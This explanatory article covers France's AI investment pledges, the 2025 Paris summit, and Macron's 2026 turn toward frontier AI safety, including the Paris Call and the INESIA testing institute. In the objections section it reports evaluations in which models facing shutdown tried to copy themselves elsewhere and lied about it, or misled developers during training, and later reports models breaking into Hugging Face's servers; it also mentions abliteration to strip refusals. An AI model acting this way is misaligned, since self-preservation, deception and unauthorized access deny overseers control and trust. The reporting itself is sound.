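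The largest pledge came from the United Arab Emirates, which promised 30 to 50 billion euros for a computing campus of up to one gigawatt. The Canadian investor Brookfield promised 20 billion by 2030, mostly for data centres. Fluidstack, a British cloud company, signed a preliminary agreement for a 10-billion-euro computing site, with a first phase due in 2026. Amazon, the French telecoms group Iliad and Mistral made smaller pledges. The total was only approximate, since the Emirati pledge alone could vary by 20 billion.

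Almost none of this was public money. Macron described the 109 billion as private investment, French and foreign. The entire budget for the second phase of the national AI strategy equaled about 1 percent of it. The state contributed by identifying 35 sites and promising electricity and quick permits. Some public money does go into individual projects through Bpifrance, a partner in the planned computing campus near Paris.

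### What investors had delivered by late 2026

Ten months after the summit, the government had secured nearly 90 billion of the 109 billion euros, according to a La Tribune report cited in Observatoire des multinationales' *Follow the money*. This does not mean that the money had been spent or the projects built. The campus near Paris is not due to open until 2028. Mistral, which had pledged its own data centre, already trains models in France, but on a far smaller scale than the campus would allow.

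The government also took time to deliver its side of the bargain. At the summit it was counting on a bill that would let it classify data centres as projects of major national interest, which speeds up planning permission and connection to the grid. The bill became law on 14 April 2026, 14 months after Macron had promised to fast-track AI projects as France had done with the rebuilding of Notre-Dame.

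On 1 June 2026 Macron opened the ninth Choose France, a yearly event for foreign investors, at Versailles. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese group SoftBank, announced up to 75 billion euros for five gigawatts of data centres (Tech Times' *SoftBank Bets Up to €75 Billion on Nuclear-Powered AI Data Centers* (2026)). Of the 93 billion euros announced at the event, 45 billion was a firm commitment, all of it from SoftBank. The rest was made up of maximum amounts that depended on conditions and plans spread over several years (Nachez (2026), in *Choose France 2026*).

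*France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) gives a higher figure for AI and data centres alone. Because these are only part of what the other total covers, the two totals must treat the conditional sums differently.

| | Paris summit, February 2025 | Choose France, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 109 billion euros | 93 billion euros, in all sectors |
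| Largest pledge | United Arab Emirates, 30 to 50 billion | SoftBank, up to 75 billion |
| Firm or secured | nearly 90 billion after ten months | 45 billion at the time of the event |

SoftBank has moved faster than most. In July it confirmed that it was going ahead with its investment (Pires (2026), in *SoftBank avança com investimento de 75 mil milhões de euros em IA*), and in November a 1.3-gigawatt SoftBank project received fast-track status (Eastmoney's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026)). The project accounts for about a quarter of the planned capacity. Fast-track status speeds up approval but does not supply chips. Data centres featured prominently again when the government publicised further Choose France investments later that month (Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026)).

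Electricity may prove to be the main limit. Chang puts the capacity promised in June at about ten gigawatts and reports that officials and investors expect delays from the grid and from permits. Running that capacity around the clock would use about 88 terawatt-hours a year, almost the whole surplus Macron advertised in 2025. Data centres rarely run at full capacity, but the projects from the Paris summit need electricity too. A national surplus also doesn't guarantee a connection at any particular site. Before the summit, Google's head of public policy in France told deputies that the energy and the available land were not always in the same place.

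### The objections

Many safety researchers saw the investment drive as part of the problem. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" on the day it ended. He thought AI might match the abilities of a country of geniuses by 2026 or 2027, and that governments were moving too slowly on security risks and job disruption. Bengio also thought the leaders had missed a chance to take the science on major risks seriously. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, complained that the summit had "guillotined" the work begun at Bletchley.

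Bengio and Bouverot disagreed about the evidence. In December 2024 the testing group Apollo Research put leading models, including OpenAI's o1, in a fictional scenario where they faced being shut down. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and some lied about it afterwards. In the same month Anthropic and Redwood Research showed a version of Claude strategically misleading its developers during training. Bengio saw such results as early signs of a loss of control and argued for precaution because the harm could be so great.

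Bouverot wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed, and the tests were contrived ones in which no model actually escaped. That was a reasonable reason to doubt that the danger was close, but a weak reason to leave it off the agenda. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, which gave the critics an example from outside the laboratory.

The wider agenda had serious defenders. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, argued that talk of existential risk had drowned out other concerns and given policymakers little they could act on. Tech Policy Press's article on the summit welcomed the lower priority given to "speculative" risks and regretted only that the United States and Britain had not signed up to it. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found agreement that the event had made room for competing visions of AI, but also fear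 that the push for deregulation would start a race to the bottom on safety.

### Did breadth require less safety?

The organisers pointed out that only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. They argued that a meeting about access, jobs and energy would give more countries a reason to come. They also said that safety had not disappeared, since it had its own working group.

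The first argument is correct about attendance. Paris drew participants from more than 100 countries, and its declaration has more than twice as many signatories as Bletchley's. But at least 22 of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, also signed in Paris, and they had already accepted a warning about catastrophic harm 15 months earlier. The new signatories may have objected to repeating that warning, but the organisers' case for breadth does not show that they did.

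The second argument is weaker. The working group existed, and the summit week included a crisis exercise on cyberattacks involving AI for 250 to 300 specialists. France also created INESIA, its institute for evaluating AI, shortly before the summit. Yet the leaders did not act on the one safety deadline that fell in Paris. Several companies had published the policies they promised in Seoul, but others, including Mistral, had not. In the declaration, the leaders neither asked those companies to catch up nor set a date for another review.

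India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and kept the Paris approach. The name stayed broad, changing from the "Action" summit to the "Impact" summit, though Macron told the audience that the New Delhi summit's real name was "AI together" (Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and one of the few people to attend all four summits, discussed how the series had moved from frontier safety to economic opportunity (Carnegie Endowment (2026)).

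Safety was still discussed at the New Delhi summit, as one subject among many. In a session for digital ministers, a British official described how the UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, and another speaker presented a report on risks that included a loss of human autonomy (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers*). After the Paris summit, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, had proposed splitting future summits into two tracks, one on governing frontier AI and one on the wider Paris agenda. This would have kept the additional countries involved without making frontier safety compete with every other subject for the leaders' attention.

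## Has Macron changed position on AI risk?

Macron set out his early worries about AI in an interview with Wired, published on 31 March 2018, two days after he launched the national strategy. He wanted the state to open up the algorithms it used so that he could assure citizens they contained no unfair bias. He was "dead against" letting a machine decide to kill without human intervention, saying that someone must always be responsible. He also argued that Europe could defend its own choices on privacy and individual freedom only by building the technology itself, because private companies drove AI in the United States and the Chinese government did not share Europe's principles.

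These worries were mostly about how people and institutions would use AI, not about systems their developers might fail to control. He spoke mainly about competitiveness from 2023 to 2025, including in his criticism of the AI Act and his speeches at the Paris summit, but his language changed in 2026.

### From Évian to the Élysée, June to September 2026

The wars in Iran and Ukraine dominated the G7 summit that Macron hosted in Évian, but he reserved the last day, 17 June, for AI. The theme of the working lunch was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". The Associated Press guest list included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and of six smaller developers: Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Every G7 country thus had a company at the lunch, days after the American cut-off.

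In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal by national leaders. They wrote that AI systems had recently been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

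France is not on the launch list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which names 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada, plus the European Commission. News reports put the number at more than 20 countries. Britain, Japan, India, the United States and China are also missing from the list. France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented two days later, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, which cautioned that not signing is different from opposing.

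On 25 September Macron received Pope Leo XIV, who had called in May for robust regulation of AI. In a speech at the Élysée, Macron asked for an "international organisation" for AI. According to Agence France-Presse, his reasons were that leaders must not let the most powerful models end up in "a few hands" that would decide for all humanity, or let the fastest advances "lead us to lose control".

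The most ambitious of the Finnish-led requests was for an international institution, so Macron is unlikely to have stayed away because he disliked that idea. He may have preferred to lead his own initiative, and he led one six weeks later.

### What the signatories of the Paris Call promised

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which is unrelated to Macron's 2018 Paris Call on cybersecurity.

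The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, built on existing frameworks. It is meant to cover misuse, especially in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would also cover the risks of growing autonomy and of models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, "including loss of control". The leaders' declaration at the Paris summit mentioned none of these risks.

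They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a public repository that could hold testing methods, risk assessments and stress test results.

The wording on independent testing is looser. Signatories promise to follow the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". But developers commit to support outside evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company that already lets outsiders test its models on its own terms could reasonably conclude that it does not need to change anything.

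Developers also commit to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Including those stages matters because the attack on Hugging Face took place during a test. Because the commitment covers only models within the developers' control, it does little about the open models that Mistral publishes, which Mistral cannot recall once people have downloaded them. For open models, the developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards, for example by abliteration, which alters a model internally so that it stops refusing requests.

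The last group of promises concerns warnings. The signatories want rapid alert systems for serious incidents and a shared way of classifying those incidents. Governments commit to giving whistleblowers, including company employees, secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. They also recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

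| | Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Finnish-led call, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 58 at first | 20 at launch | 9 by 10 November |
| Companies | none | none | 9 or 10, depending on the list |
| Human control | no mention of losing it | AI must stay under human control | loss of control is a risk to evaluate |
| Testing | no promise | mandatory before release | independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
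| New international body | none for frontier models | explore creating one | explore a "cooperation mechanism" on incidents |

The Paris Call does not include the international organisation that Macron had asked for in September. It also has no deadlines, funding or procedure for checking whether anyone keeps their promises. Its main advance over the Finnish-led call is that developers signed it.

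### Who signed and who stayed out

The early lists of supporters differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All but France had signed the Finnish-led call. The Canadian page also names ten companies and four civil-society supporters, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, and describes the list as still open.

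A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added. Sakana AI no longer appeared, which left nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The wording also varies slightly, with "verification" among the urgent priorities in the French and Dutch versions but not in the Canadian one.

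Britain's signature is the most telling addition because Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. 10 Downing Street's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), does not mention signing. It records that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and planned to work on AI standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

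The United States did not sign despite Bessent's presence, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google is the most surprising absence among the companies because it was the only one of the nine developers on the Évian guest list missing from the first list of signatories in November. Germany, Spain and the European Commission had backed the Finnish-led call but were not on either list for the Paris one.

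CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call lacks enforcement and sets no shared limits on risk. The group had helped to organise an international appeal in 2025 for "red lines", things no AI system should be allowed to do, and had asked governments to agree on them by the end of 2026. The Paris Call mentions no such lines and is weaker on this point than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which it cites as groundwork. In Seoul, each company promised to define the level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or release a model that it could not keep below that level.

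Macron in effect defended the approach in advance when he wrote in a social media post about the meeting that "the commitment of each" participant would guarantee safety. Stricter terms might well have driven away some of the companies, and their signatures set his text apart. But the Seoul promises were voluntary too, and not every company kept them.

### INESIA, the French testing body

If France is to help evaluate frontier models, INESIA will do most of the work. Its four members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms for regulators. The secretariat-general for defence and national security, which reports to the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

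The government chose not to create a new legal entity for INESIA, so the institute started without its own staff and relied on people employed by its four members. This made it quick to set up and gave it access to specialists in both security and measurement, but it also left the institute dependent on its members' priorities.

INESIA represents France in the network of public AI institutes that the Paris Call names as a basis for common methods. France was a founding member of the network in November 2024. The network's joint exercises produced some of the first published tests with French participation. In a 2025 exercise, institutes from Singapore, Japan, Britain, France and elsewhere examined whether AI agents leaked sensitive data, assisted fraud or posed cybersecurity risks, and how much the results depended on the language used.

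The UK AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, had more than 100 technical staff and about 66 million pounds a year in 2025. That annual sum is roughly twice the 36 million euros that France set aside for INESIA in total. Since 2024, the British institute has tested leading American models before their release. On these figures, Britain was much better equipped than France to carry out an agreement on evaluation, though France had the standing to host one.

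### A change of mind, or an old aim in new words?

The best evidence that Macron really changed position is his treatment of the risk of losing control of AI. Before the Paris summit, his envoy Anne Bouverot saw no evidence of such a risk and kept it off the agenda. In September 2026 Macron raised it himself, and in November it was included in a text he sponsored. He cited events as the reason, writing on 9 November that AI brought "real risks" to collective security and that people had already seen this happen. He did not name an incident, but the attack on Hugging Face, a company with French founders, fits the description. Models had also become far more capable since early 2025.

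The Paris Call also departs from Macron's 2023 position that Europe should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. Developers now promise to monitor a model during training and stop it if necessary, before it has any use. If Macron had wanted only to protect French industry, he would have had little reason to ask Mistral for such a promise, or to mention tampering with open models.

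Other evidence points to continuity. In his speech before the pope, Macron put the concentration of AI in a few hands ahead of the loss of control, and he was almost certainly not thinking of French companies. He argued much the same in 2018. Six days after the Paris Call, he set the goal of a gigawatt of European computing power. On 2 December the presidency published another appeal with a very similar name, Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). The same day, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced the new European laboratory EFAI as a boost for "sovereign" AI research. Euronews' *Sommet des Tech Creators à Paris* (2026) described the companies at that week's summit as joining forces to "win the AI race".

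The Paris Call also relies on voluntary promises, as did the codes of conduct that France proposed in 2023. Within the EU, it overlaps heavily with the AI Act's existing duties for the most powerful models. France was absent from the Finnish-led call, which asked for mandatory testing.

Fear of concentration is more than a cover for industrial policy, because a handful of companies with far more capable systems than anyone else could be dangerous even if those systems obeyed them perfectly. But Macron's remedy can make loss of control harder to prevent. If more laboratories compete to build the most advanced models, there are more models to test and more pressure to release them early. Macron has not explained how he would choose between reducing concentration and preventing loss of control if the two aims conflicted.

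The record is therefore stronger evidence that Macron has changed his beliefs about the danger than that he has become willing to give up more to reduce it. He has not asked any French developer to slow down, and his largest spending plans are still for computing. Giving INESIA the staff and money to test frontier models regularly and proposing a concrete design for the international organisation would both be stronger evidence than another declaration.

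### Children and the 2027 election

Macron has gone further on children. The day after the Paris Call, he argued for banning AI wherever it threatens them, according to Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026). This is less of a departure than it sounds, because he had promised to protect children even in his February 2025 speech to investors, and banning products that harm minors fits his earlier preference for regulating how AI is used.

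The documents released that day are milder than a ban. The Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter of commitments, sets out common principles and a programme of independent research, with annexes on how to evaluate products and communicate the results.

The presidency also received a report on generative AI and vulnerable users, titled "Protecting without preventing" in translation. The AI researcher Serena Villata and the psychiatrists Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina led the nine experts, who looked at chatbots, AI companions and toys with built-in AI. They held 55 hearings and made 18 recommendations. Generative AI had 33 million users in France at the start of 2026, and a quarter of the population expressed fears about its risks, according to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d'experts « IA générative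 et vulnérabilités »* (2026).

Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term, so his successor will decide whether to keep these promises. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the candidate of the left-wing party La France insoumise, is usually a fierce opponent, but he said Macron had "made the right choice" in calling for a world authority on AI. He noted that the pope, China and more than 20 countries wanted one too.

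Socialist leader Olivier Faure, who is seeking the nomination through a primary, has made more detailed proposals. He wants leaders and a group of experts to meet every year to review AI, as they do for the climate. This resembles the international panel Macron announced with Justin Trudeau in 2018. In France, Faure would create a public authority, modelled on the medicines agency, to test AI systems before they go on sale and identify high-risk ones. The Paris Call gives no French body such a role.

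By early December the candidates broadly agreed that France must prepare for economic and social upheaval from AI, according to Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026). They clashed over how to achieve technological sovereignty and how much of the work Europe should do.
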